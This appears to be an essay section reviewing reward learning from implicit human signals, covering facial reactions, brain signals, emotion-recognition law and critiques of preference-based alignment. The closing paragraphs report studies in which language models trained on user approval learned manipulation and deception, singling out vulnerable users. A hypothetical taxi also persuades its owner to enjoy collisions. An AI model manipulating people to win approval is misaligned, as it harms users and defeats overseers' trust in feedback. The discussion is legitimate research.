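Researchers can't choose what a facial reaction measures, so they have to find out. Besides reward, Cui and colleagues tried to predict the return from an action if the taxi drove optimally afterwards, whether the action was optimal, its advantage, and a measure of surprise. On recordings left out of training, none of the networks trained to predict these other statistics did better than always guessing the average.

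Cui and colleagues suspect that the labels were the problem. A person's face changes little from one time step to the next, but the label can change completely. If the taxi makes a good move and then a bad one, the network receives two nearly identical inputs, one labelled "optimal" and the other "not optimal", and can reduce its training error only by memorizing such examples. Pickups and crashes usually have uneventful steps between them, so a network trained only on those moments avoids most of these conflicts. The researchers add that they calculated returns as if the drive would never end, although it stopped after 200 steps.

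The failure is therefore weak evidence that faces reflect reward rather than advantage, because the test for reward was easier. A fairer comparison would train every version on the same well-separated moments. The surprise measure was the difference between the return if the taxi kept driving in its usual haphazard way after an action and the return if it drove optimally from then on. That has little to do with surprise in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't depend on what a watcher expects.

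Timing makes the labels harder to assign. Facial reactions tended to start between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. For feedback given with buttons, a single correction for reaction time has been enough. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used just over a second for a different task. No single delay can match facial reactions to events when their start times vary by more than six seconds.

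A reaction that starts before a crash can't be a response to the lost money. It could be a response to the taxi turning towards the parked car, which lowers the return the watcher can expect. But some of these early reactions may be late reactions to the previous event.

### Separating reward from expectation

Perhaps people react when things turn out better or worse than they expected. The signal would then be

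reward + γ × (return expected now) − (return expected a moment ago)

In reinforcement learning, this surprise is called the *temporal-difference error*. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that its average is the advantage, provided the expectations match the agent's current policy. A watcher who understands how the taxi drives would then, on average, show the advantage on their face, as a COACH trainer reports it with a button. People would react little at the moment of impact if they saw the crash coming. They would also react when an error they expected doesn't happen, which plain reward can't explain.

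Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) found in *REACT* that people can react differently to the same behaviour at different times. Seventy-two people played six games of Space Invaders with a robot partner. In the first two games, the robot never crossed to the person's side of the screen to help. It came over three times per game in the next two, and once per game in the last two. People's faces were more active during the robot's visits in the middle two games than in the last two. They were also more active during its first visit than its sixth.

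This could be because people got used to being helped, or because they got bored. The visits in the last two games also came at the end, after the robot had cleared its own side, so the situation wasn't quite the same. In a second experiment, 40 people became slightly less expressive over 24 actions by a robot photographer, but more expressive within each series of four actions before a photo. Neither experiment measured what people expected.

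Robotaxi could be adapted to control what the watcher expects. The taxi would drive onto covered squares, each containing a passenger or nothing. A sign would show the watcher the chance of a passenger, which would be 80 per cent for half the squares and 20 per cent for the rest. The watcher would still earn $6 per passenger.

| Chance shown | What the taxi finds | Reward | Reward minus expected reward |
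|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Passenger | 6 | 1.2 |
| 20% | Passenger | 6 | 4.8 |
| 80% | Nothing | 0 | −4.8 |
| 20% | Nothing | 0 | −1.2 |

If facial reactions depend on reward, people will look equally pleased in the first two rows and won't react in the last two. If they depend on how the reward compares with what people expected, the unlikely passengers will please people more, and an empty square marked 80 per cent will disappoint them even though they have lost nothing. If they depend only on how surprising the outcome is, whether good or bad, they will look alike in the two middle rows. The researchers should also film people as each sign appears, because a smile at "80 per cent" comes before any money changes hands and so would have to be a response to expected return.

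A hundred covered squares would give about ten examples of each unlikely outcome. Randomizing the order of the signs would keep boredom from being mistaken for a change in expectations.

What facial reactions signal would affect how a taxi should learn from them. If they reflect surprise, people will smile less at each pickup as the taxi improves, because they will expect it. A network trained on reactions to a haphazard taxi could then wrongly lower its estimate of a passenger's value as the smiles fade.

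## Whether reactions nobody meant as feedback can be read

Someone who winces when the taxi hits a parked car may not be trying to do anything, unlike a driver trying to reach a passenger or an annotator trying to answer a question.

Signals are easier to interpret when people produce them intentionally. The driver steers toward a goal, so the steering is evidence about the reward, and the annotator's answer is about the two clips in the question. A wince has no goal or question to link it to the taxi, so the observer has to work out whether the watcher was reacting to the taxi at all, which event caused the reaction, and whether the watcher liked that event.

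Suppose again that people look happy after 60 per cent of gains and 30 per cent of losses, so a happy face doubles the odds of a gain. But now the watcher spends half the drive looking at a phone, and looks happy 45 per cent of that time whatever the taxi does. Happy faces then follow 52.5 per cent of gains and 37.5 per cent of losses, so each one should multiply the odds by only 1.4. Five happy faces after passengers should multiply the odds that passengers are a gain by about 5, but a learner that assumes the watcher never looks away multiplies them by 32.

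A longer drive makes up for this kind of distraction, but not for one that depends on what the taxi does. If a friend laughs at every crash and the watcher laughs along, the learner will become more and more confident that crashes are good.

Unintended reactions do have one advantage, which is that someone who doesn't know a machine is learning from their face has no reason to exaggerate in order to teach it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person who tries to teach can mislead a learner built for ordinary behaviour.

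### What a face expresses

The traditional view in psychology is that facial expressions reveal feelings. Disappointment makes a person frown, so an observer can infer the disappointment from the frown. If this is right, a taxi that learns what disappointment looks like on some people can recognise it on others.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on whether facial expressions reveal emotions in *Emotional expressions reconsidered*. They found that people do smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. But how people express an emotion varies a lot between cultures, between situations and even between people in the same situation, and similar expressions can go with different emotions.

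Crivelli and Fridlund (2018), in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, argue that people use their faces to affect what others do, and reject the readout view altogether. On their account, a person smiles to invite others to play or be friendly and scowls to press them to give way, whatever that person feels.

EMPATHIC can train its network without taking a side, because the network links facial movements to rewards and never estimates an emotion. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) reviews how robots could use people's reactions to detect their own mistakes. It recommends this approach, advising researchers to look for correlations between social cues and failures instead of a fixed meaning in the cues. People also move their faces when they yawn, sneeze or adjust to bright light.

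The disagreement matters more when the network is used outside the laboratory. If faces express feelings, what the network learned from students alone in a room should hold wherever people feel the same way about gains and losses. If people use their faces to influence others, their reactions also depend on who else is there. Somebody watching the taxi at home might grin at a crash to share the joke with their partner, and a network trained on solitary students would have no examples of that. Candon and colleagues similarly warn in their work on REACT that the same nonverbal cue may mean different things in different contexts.

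### Using a reaction as a reason to ask

One way to deal with an ambiguous face is to ask the person about it. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that does this. It measures muscle movements in the face with OpenFace, which EMPATHIC also uses. A trained model estimates, moment by moment, whether the person might be responding to an error. The robot pauses if the model flags more than half of a four-second window and the robot is moving or stopped less than three seconds ago. A language model also checks speech for remarks that sound like a response to an error but don't say what went wrong.

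After pausing, the robot asks a yes-or-no question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person says something is wrong, the robot apologises and runs a pre-programmed recovery. If the person says all is well, the robot carries on, and for a while it needs stronger evidence from the person's face before it pauses again. The person can also report an error aloud at any time.

Twenty-eight people took part, half with this robot and half with one that only waited for spoken reports. Everybody built a bench out of pipes with their robot, then told it how to pack food and office supplies into two boxes. The researchers had programmed the robots to make mistakes, such as handing over the wrong pipe or putting a jar of nuts in with the office supplies.

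| | Bench, robot reads reactions | Bench, robot waits for reports | Packing, robot reads reactions | Packing, robot waits for reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Average delay | 8.98 s | 11.22 s | 4.78 s | 6.74 s |
| Errors detected through faces or unplanned remarks | 38.5% | none | 53.8% | none |

The robot that read reactions detected errors about two seconds sooner on both tasks, but the reactions explain only part of this. People who worked with it also reported errors aloud sooner, after 9.8 seconds instead of 11.2 on the bench task and 4.0 instead of 6.7 on the packing task, perhaps because its questions made them feel their reports were welcome. On the packing task, the robot took slightly longer to detect errors from reactions than from spoken reports, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Facial reactions alone accounted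 for about 23 per cent of the errors detected on the bench task and 46 per cent on the packing task.

The face model's performance is still impressive, because the model had trained on other people's reactions during a different assembly task and had no examples of packing. That is a harder test of transfer than EMPATHIC's sorting task, where the faces were familiar. But the model only had to detect a possible error, not estimate how bad it was.

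Reactions also revealed complaints that people would have kept to themselves. One participant hadn't planned to report a mistake because they weren't sure the robot could fix it, but they reported it when the robot asked. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had made a mistake, and was relieved when it detected the mistake by itself.

The detection percentages include only real errors, so they don't measure how often the robot interrupted people when nothing was wrong. Participants didn't seem to mind these false alarms, and some took the robot's questions as a sign that it was a good teammate. Each person used the robot for only one session, so it's unclear whether they would feel the same after a month.

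In this design, the robot uses the person's face to decide when to ask a question, then acts on the answer. If it misreads a smile, the user loses a few seconds, but the robot doesn't learn a wrong reward function. The taxi could do something similar by asking "Was that bad?" after a passenger winces. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement between their reward networks in the same way, as an easy way to choose which questions were worth asking.

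### Coffee in a hallway

Laboratory participants can't easily wander off or look at their phones. To find out what people do when they can, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. Forty-nine people used it in 39 sessions, 26 of them alone and 13 in groups of two to seven. The robot made 43 errors, some of which the researchers had programmed, such as failing to put a cup under the machine. The coders found reactions to 42 of the 43 errors (98 per cent), which is promising for learning from reactions. However, they could see the errors on the video, which may have made them more likely to notice small reactions.

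The kinds of reaction are less encouraging:

| Behaviour | Share of errors that drew it | Share of sessions that included it outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Using a phone | 5% | 38% |

The two columns cover very different lengths of time, so the first row doesn't show that smiles are unrelated to errors. An average session lasted 5.4 minutes, while people's first reaction to an error lasted about 9.5 seconds. If smiles outside errors came at random moments and appeared in 62 per cent of sessions, one would start in any given 9.5 seconds only about 3 per cent of the time. This figure is rough because real smiles come in bunches, but it suggests that a smile is decent evidence that something has just happened.

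A smile doesn't show whether the event that prompted it was good. People smiled at most of the robot's mistakes, so a robot that treated smiles as approval could learn to make more mistakes. Smiles were also a poor guide to good and bad events in the EMPATHIC recordings, and the hallway results make it less likely that this was specific to one video game. Grimaces and shocked looks were much clearer signs of a mistake, but each followed less than a quarter of the mistakes.

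Helping the robot was both clear and fairly common. Because helping is an action, the person presumably did it for a reason, and a robot could use the noisy-choice rule to treat it as a correction. A robot could therefore interpret the most useful reaction in the hallway without a theory of facial expressions.

The delays were even longer and more varied than in the laboratory. Facial reactions to the taxi started at most 3.6 seconds after an event. In the hallway, people reacted an average of 18.8 seconds after they could first have spotted the error, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. A network like EMPATHIC's, which uses a short stretch of video around each event, would miss many of these reactions or match them to whatever the robot was doing by then.

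People also reacted to each other. Groups spoke 68.6 sentences per session, compared with 3.1 for people on their own, and much of what they said had nothing to do with the robot. Groups also gave some detail about 22 of the 23 errors, such as a guess that the robot hadn't pressed hard enough to puncture the coffee pod, while people on their own did so for only 3 out of 20.

Every member of every group reacted visibly or audibly to errors, but not everyone who used the robot alone did. Crivelli and Fridlund's theory predicts this difference, because a person alone with the robot has nobody to influence. The comparison isn't a clean test of the theory, since people in groups could also react to their friends' reactions, and the researchers didn't assign people to use the robot alone or in groups.

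Some reactions came from misunderstandings. The robot used two cups for each drink so that the drink wouldn't be too hot to hold, but some people thought this was an error. If the robot had learned from their faces, it might have switched to one cup, and people could have burned their fingers. Lang and colleagues found the same problem with comparisons, where people's answers reflect what they believe happened.

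Seven people came back for more coffee, and three of them reacted when the robot didn't repeat an earlier mistake. One smiled and gave it a thumbs up. This fits the idea that people react to how an outcome compares with what they expected, but three people are too few to confirm it. A robot with no record of the earlier visit could not infer what the thumbs up was for.

Repeat visitors also lost interest. Five of the seven stopped filming the robot, and three walked away, read the consent forms or looked at their phones while it worked. Candon and colleagues found a similar, statistically significant decline in their photography experiment, but the order of the robot's actions explained little of the variation between reactions. They warn that robots may fail to adjust when people's reactions become more muted.

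Muted reactions needn't be a problem if the learner treats a blank face as missing evidence. In EMPATHIC's update, a blank face has no effect if the network gives all three rewards the same probability. But if most of the blank faces in its training data followed roadblocks, for example, a bored user's blank face would gradually lead the taxi to treat everything as a roadblock.

### Brain signals

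Some researchers have measured brain activity instead of facial reactions, using electrodes on the scalp to record electrical signals (electroencephalography, or EEG). When people notice a mistake, including one made by a robot, the recording contains a pattern called an *error-related potential*. *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) describes its average shape as a dip after about 0.2 seconds, a peak after 0.3 and another dip after 0.4. This timing makes the pattern far easier to match to an event than a facial reaction, and people who can't move or speak can produce it too. But it mainly distinguishes errors from correct actions, so it may not show whether hitting a parked car is worse than hitting a roadblock.

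Real people have already trained robots in this way. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a review, found 13 studies, all in laboratories. In one series, a person made gestures and a robot arm had to learn which action each gesture called for. A program detected the person's error potentials in real time, with about 87 per cent accuracy, and used them as the reward.

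Several newer studies use recordings instead. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a simulated arm learned to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. Its reward combined signals from the task, such as success and collisions, with a program's estimate, from EEG, of the probability that a person had noticed an error. The EEG recordings came from 12 people in an earlier experiment. For each person, the researchers trained the program on the other 11.

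In the last third of training, the arm succeeded 39 per cent of the time. An arm trained without the EEG signal never succeeded in that period, while one trained with a detailed hand-written reward function succeeded 54 per cent of the time. This suggests that a learner can benefit from a signal this unreliable. But the 12 people had been watching a different robot, so their recordings can't reflect what they thought of anything the simulated arm did, and the study doesn't show that the arm learned what they wanted.

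Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, reused the recordings and varied how much the EEG signal counted towards the reward. The success rate was 22 per cent without the signal, 37 per cent with a weight of 0.3 and 14 per cent with 0.5. They suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the noise in the signal and makes the arm too cautious. In the earlier experiment, the highest of the three weights tested, 0.7, worked best. The two experiments defined the reward slightly differently, so the weights aren't strictly comparable, but no single weight is safe for a designer to copy.

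*Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* uses error potentials to train a different kind of agent, one that identifies the movement a person is imagining. The researchers again validated it on recorded data.

Another method, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but its timing is less precise because blood flow takes five to seven seconds to respond. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and a flapping bird, then trained programs to detect from the recordings whether the agent was performing well.

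They scored the programs with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. With two categories, good and bad performance, guessing would score 0.50. The programs averaged 0.67 for people whose other recordings were in the training data, and about 0.49 for new people. Calibrating the program with a fifth of a new person's data raised the average for new people to about 0.55, only slightly better than guessing. They also cut the recordings into overlapping windows a few seconds long. If some of these went into the training data and their neighbours into the test data, even the 0.67 is too high.

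An earlier report, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), apparently describes the same 25 people and gives a higher average score of about 0.77 for two categories. The score seems to depend a good deal on how researchers process the data. Neither study used the signal to train an agent.

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues took that step in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026), using stored recordings from 21 people. They used the program's output in three ways to help a simulated arm learn to pick up a cube. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to choose which past experiences the arm should learn from helped a little, and using it to adjust the estimated value of each action helped most. The benefit shrank when they added random errors to the output, so the arm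 was making some use of the signal.

However, the program had learned from data on the same people, and the researchers labelled an action as good if it was close to what a well-trained robot would do, whatever the watchers thought of it. If a watcher liked a slow, careful movement that such a robot wouldn't make, the training data would label the watcher's satisfied brain activity as a response to a mistake. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed people's judgments matched the robot's standard. In EMPATHIC, the payment at least gave the watchers a reason to share the standard used in the labels.

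*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) comes closer to measuring what people want. It trains a program to estimate from EEG how satisfied a user is with a generated image, and uses that estimate to steer the image generator. The researchers hope this will help people who have difficulty speaking or moving. But the users were evaluating the images when they gave the signal, so it is closer to a rating given without pressing a button than to an unintended reaction.

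### When people know a machine is reading them

The EMPATHIC researchers didn't tell participants how they would use the recordings. A company selling a robot that learns from faces should tell its customers how the robot works, but they could then start performing for the camera.

Acting might make faces easier to read, though not necessarily a more accurate guide to what people want. In the science museum, the network did slightly better on visitors who had been told to use their faces. But a user who finds roadblocks mildly annoying might scowl dramatically at the first one so that the taxi quickly learns to avoid them. A network trained on people who weren't performing could take this for a loss of 5 instead of 1. The taxi would then avoid roadblocks, but if it had to hit something, it would hit the parked car instead of a roadblock.

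People may also hide their reactions. The participant who felt uncomfortable criticising the robot might have kept a straight face if they had known it was detecting frowns, and an employee might do the same with a robot that belongs to their boss. Retraining the network on people who know that it reads their expressions would help, but users may keep changing their expressions as they find out what the robot responds to. Their expressions then become a form of teaching, so the robot needs a model of how people teach.

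Error potentials are probably much harder to fake, which makes them attractive as evidence. For the same reason, someone wearing an EEG cap may be unable to keep a judgment private. If so, agreeing to wear the cap means agreeing in advance to reveal reactions they might have preferred to hide.

To get consent, Stiber and colleagues taped a line around the coffee robot and put up signs explaining that anyone who crossed it would be recorded. A depth camera detected people approaching, but the system didn't store its images. Users then gave explicit consent on a touch screen before ordering, and the researchers left passers-by out of the analysis. This worked in a hallway, where people could choose to stay behind the line. It would be harder in a home, where visitors and children walk past the robot whether or not they have agreed to be recorded.

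### European law on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which includes data derived from images of the face. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk, although the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. It also requires anyone using an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt, so a repeat of the EMPATHIC experiment would probably be exempt too.

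It's unclear whether these rules would cover a product that maps faces to rewards. The Act's preamble lists satisfaction and amusement as examples of emotions. It excludes software that merely detects an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless it uses the expression to infer an emotion. A developer could argue that EMPATHIC's network estimates whether a taxi has just earned 6 points or lost 5, and that its output doesn't include an emotion.

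That argument is fairly good for Robotaxi, where the reward is a fact about the game. It is weaker for a robot in somebody's kitchen, where nobody earns $6 when the robot does well. A high output there can only mean something like "the user is pleased", which is very close to satisfaction. The robot would also be working out what the user wants it to do, which might count as inferring an intention. The general definition probably covers such a product. The workplace ban is narrower, because it mentions emotions but not intentions.

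The difference would matter to a warehouse that wanted to use the packing robot from the 2025 experiment. The safety exception might cover a robot that stops when a worker looks alarmed by its swinging arm, but it would be hard to apply to one that reads a worker's face to tell whether it has put a jar of nuts in the wrong box. To use the robot that way, the company would have to argue that it detects reactions to errors and not emotions. Otherwise the company could switch off the face-reading and have the robot wait for workers to speak up, which took about two seconds longer in the experiment.

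## Whether any of the three signals reveals values

In Robotaxi, the researchers set three numbers that define what every participant should want, so a participant's driving, facial reactions and answers all concern the same numbers. Outside the laboratory, nobody sets such numbers in advance, and what a person does, feels and says may not agree.

Cui and colleagues claim only to infer the rewards of a task, as "task learning" in their title indicates. An assistant that helps somebody run their life would need to infer something closer to that person's values, and it isn't obvious that any of the three signals reveals that.

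### Choosing, feeling and endorsing

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman separated two meanings of the economists' word "utility". *Decision utility* is the weight a person gives an outcome when choosing, which an observer infers from the choice. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels as it happens. People can also reflect on which outcome they endorse, and that judgement may match neither. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the word "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered.

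Suppose a woman can spend her evenings looking at her phone, playing cards with her flatmates or practising the violin. Most nights she looks at her phone. A camera in the flat would show that she is happiest when she plays cards. When a friend asks her how she would like to spend her evenings, she says practising the violin, and she means it.

| Signal | What it mainly tracks | What an assistant would conclude she wants |
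|---|---|---|
| Actions | What she chooses | Her phone |
| Facial reactions | What she feels at the time | Cards |
| Stated preferences | What she endorses on reflection | The violin |

The matching is only rough, because a face is an unreliable guide to a feeling and some actions, such as signing up for a year of violin lessons, follow a lot of reflection. Answers also depend on the question and on when somebody asks it. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would personally enjoy a language model that can write out copyrighted short stories, but that doesn't mean they think it would be right to build one. And if the friend had asked while the woman was looking at her phone, she might have said she wanted another ten minutes.

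### One reward function and more evidence

An optimist would say that the woman has a single reward function, which her actions, face and answers each measure imperfectly. If so, collecting more of each should eventually reveal it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this view but acknowledge that its central assumption, that people act to satisfy their preferences, has been very successful in economics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the view mathematical support by proving that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey certain rules of consistency.

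A learner that multiplies the evidence together can favor one signal just because it observes that signal more often. Suppose each evening the woman spends on her phone shifts the odds by 2 to 1 in one direction, and each sincere answer she gives her friend shifts them by 2 to 1 in the other. If she picks up the phone on twenty evenings and her friend asks only once, the evenings outweigh the answer by about 500,000 to 1.

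The learner could assume a low β for the evenings, so that each one counts for less. But setting β low for the evenings and high for the answer assumes that the answer is right and the evenings are mistakes, and the learner was supposed to find out whether this is true.

### Everything a person would ever do

Paul Christiano, who also led the 2017 experiments with video clips, argues that even a complete record of how a person would behave would not show which actions are mistakes. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a full table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem", because real learners have far less data and computing power, and he thinks it is still unsolved.

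This is a direct reason to doubt that more signals will help. The table already contains the woman's answer to every possible question, including every comparison between two clips. If facial movements count as actions, it also contains every smile. Someone could study the whole table and still not know whether the phone is a bad habit or something she really likes.

Christiano points out that even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate that person, mistakes included, so the usual machine learning remedy of a more accurate model isn't enough. To do better than the person, the machine has to discard the mistakes, so the model of mistakes matters most. He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is really optimizing doesn't help either, because he thinks the most likely principled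 answer is something like "reproductive success", which few people want an assistant to pursue for them.

Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point formally with their theorem about planners and rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues probably offer the best reply to both. They argue that people's mistakes aren't arbitrary, because many of them come from having limited time, memory and attention. The idea that people use these limited resources sensibly is called *resource rationality*. It implies, for instance, that people will fall back on habits when planning takes a lot of time or attention. A learner that assumes resource rationality has a reason to reject the theory that the woman is trying to make herself miserable, and to give more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought.

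On this account, she chooses the phone at nine in the evening because it takes no planning, and her answer on Sunday is better evidence of what she wants. This reading is sensible, but it depends on deciding that a rested, reflective person has more authority than a tired one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are open about this and present it as part of the appeal. They say only that the approach may avoid the problem, and it would not easily account for someone who has thought hard about what they want and reached a conclusion they don't act on even when rested.

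Another reply is that an assistant needn't settle the matter. A reader commenting on Christiano's essay suggests that when a person's preferences are unclear, a machine should protect their ability to choose, even if this satisfies their preferences less well. For the woman with the violin, that might mean keeping it in tune and leaving the decision to her.

Christiano also accepts that the problem is manageable in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Robotaxi is about as narrow as a domain can be, so success there is little evidence that the approach would work in harder cases.

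### Reasons behind preferences

Christiano allows that there may be a set of wants behind the behaviour, but doubts that anyone knows how to extract it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object instead that preferences are the wrong thing to look for. A preference only ranks one option above another. Values, as they use the word, are concepts such as honesty, health and beauty, which people apply when working out what to prefer. Two people may both prefer the violin to the phone, one because she loves music and the other because she wants to impress her father. If the father dies, their preferences may then differ, and a learner that recorded only the ranking could not predict the change.

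They also deny that people can always put their values on one scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either. One test for this is to add a small bonus, such as a free flight, to one option. The bonus should settle the choice if the options are exactly equal, but not if the person can't compare them. Experiments have found such gaps in people's preferences.

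A reward function cannot represent such a gap. If the person picks each country half the time, the noisy-choice rule gives both the same reward, and an assistant that plans with those rewards would move the person abroad for the sake of the flight.

Rewards for single steps also can't easily represent commitments that extend over time. Suppose a taxi driver has promised to collect the farther of the two passengers first. The Robotaxi reward function gives 6 for either passenger, so it can't represent that collecting the nearer one first breaks the promise. A programmer could fix this by adding the promise to the state description, but would first have to know that promises matter.

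Defenders of reward learning can answer many of these points with better mathematics, such as learning a separate reward for each value and leaving some options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend several such methods. Defenders could also treat "honest" or "healthy" as features and learn a weight for each, as Abbeel and Ng did with features of driving, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this too simple. Judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier, which is very different from counting roadblocks.

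They accept reward functions for choices such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another and a single number can represent the result well enough. They object to extending that number to the rest of a person's life.

They propose instead that a general assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant. It would recognise that some choices are hard, help the person make an informed decision, respect their values even when these conflict with an immediate request, and refuse to harm others. They argue that current training already does something like this, because contractors judge answers by standards such as helpfulness.

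This describes what the contractors do well, but it doesn't solve the inference problem. Developers would still have to learn the standard from people's judgements, so inattention, hidden information and disagreement would still cause difficulties. The assistant would also still have to learn what each user wants, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. Their proposal changes what the evidence is meant to show and makes the assistant's uncertainty less damaging.

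*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, goes further than earlier critics and opposes aligning AI with people's combined preferences at all. It argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. In its full title, the paper calls for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws. But somebody has to decide which preferences are aspirations and which are flaws. This is Christiano's problem of separating wants from mistakes, applied to a whole society.

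### Preferences that change

So far the woman's three signals have disagreed at a single moment, but they may also change over time. If she practises the violin for a year, she may come to enjoy it more than cards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current methods for training language models on preferences because they treat those preferences as static and shared by everybody.

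Some changes in preference are easy to deal with. If she dislikes a piece only because she has never heard it played well, an assistant can aim for what she would want if she knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a partial solution, because many changes don't come from learning a fact. Tastes drift, people adapt to what is available, and sometimes they set out to change what they value. In these cases the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one, so it isn't clear which one an assistant should serve.

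An assistant that aims to satisfy people also has an incentive to change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. If success means satisfying whatever preferences people express, nothing distinguishes a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want. For example, if a taxi could persuade its owner to enjoy collisions with parked cars, it would have twice as many objects to collect. The owner would be more satisfied than before, so satisfaction scores would not reveal the problem.

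### Two recent attempts to infer more

In work from February 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues combine preference learning with inverse reinforcement learning to try to learn named values. They start with a list of values, such as sustainability, comfort and efficiency for people choosing routes. In the preference-learning stage, experts compare trajectories on one value at a time and indicate how *much* better one is than the other. A neural network turns these comparisons into a reward function for each value. The program then applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to a particular person's behaviour to find the weight that person gives to each value.

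The result is easier to interpret than a single reward function, because it shows what the person is trading off. But the method relies on strong assumptions. The list of values must be complete, everybody must mean roughly the same thing by each value, and a person's overall judgement must be a weighted sum of them with no negative weights. People must also choose rationally according to their values, and other motives can matter only when options tie. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations, with no human data.

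In one of these, a firefighter had to balance professionalism against proximity (here, saving as many lives as possible even in dangerous conditions). The program recovered the weights almost exactly. For example, it estimated true weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800.

It did less well on the road network, where fast roads also tend to save fuel. The next table shows one of its worst errors.

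| Value | True weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability (fuel) | 0 | 0.148 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.405 |
| Efficiency (time) | 0.67 | 0.447 |

With these weights, the program still predicted correctly 95 per cent of the time which of two randomly chosen routes the traveller would prefer, and its own routes matched the traveller's. But it had given sustainability a fair amount of weight, even though the traveller did not care about it at all.

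That would matter if the roads changed. Suppose a new fast route takes 1 unit of time and 3 of fuel, the slow route takes 1.5 of time and 1 of fuel, and both are equally comfortable. The real traveller takes the fast one. Under the learned weights, the weighted total (leaving out comfort) is 0.89 for the fast route and 0.82 for the slow one, so an assistant would choose the slow one because its total is lower. Predicting people's choices well is therefore weak evidence of knowing their values, even in a simulation where those values are a weighted sum.

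*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026) drops a different simplification, that people already know what they like. It considers someone who is still finding out, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. An observer sees what the viewer watches but not how much they enjoy it.

One kind of learner is a *no-regret* viewer, whose average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can do nearly as well as this viewer by assuming that whatever the viewer watched last is their favourite. But the observer can't reliably learn anything else about the viewer's preferences. A viewer who only watches thrillers may love them and hate everything else, or may not care what they watch.

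The other kind of learner follows the noisy-choice rule, using estimates of their own enjoyment that become accurate over time. This viewer keeps choosing less enjoyable films now and then, and how often they do so is informative:

estimated reward of a film type = (log of its share − average log share) / β

The rewards are measured relative to their average. If the viewer ends up choosing thrillers 70 per cent of the time, comedies 20 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, then with β = 1 the estimates are 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. The early experiments distort the shares less as the record grows. The paper proves that if the viewer learns fast enough, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero, roughly halving each time the record quadruples in length.

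These results are theorems without experiments, and they require the observer to know β. They also assume that the viewer has always had one fixed reward function and is only discovering it. If someone watches documentaries in order to come to enjoy them, and succeeds, the observer would interpret this change as the viewer discovering a taste they already had.

### Winning approval

If a signal is only a proxy for what a person wants, a machine that pursues the signal hard enough may find ways to get it without serving the person. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warned that language models trained on human feedback probably have an incentive to win their labellers' approval by any available means. For example, an authoritative tone can lead a labeller to approve a wrong answer.

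In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to get positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users in realistic kinds of conversation. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

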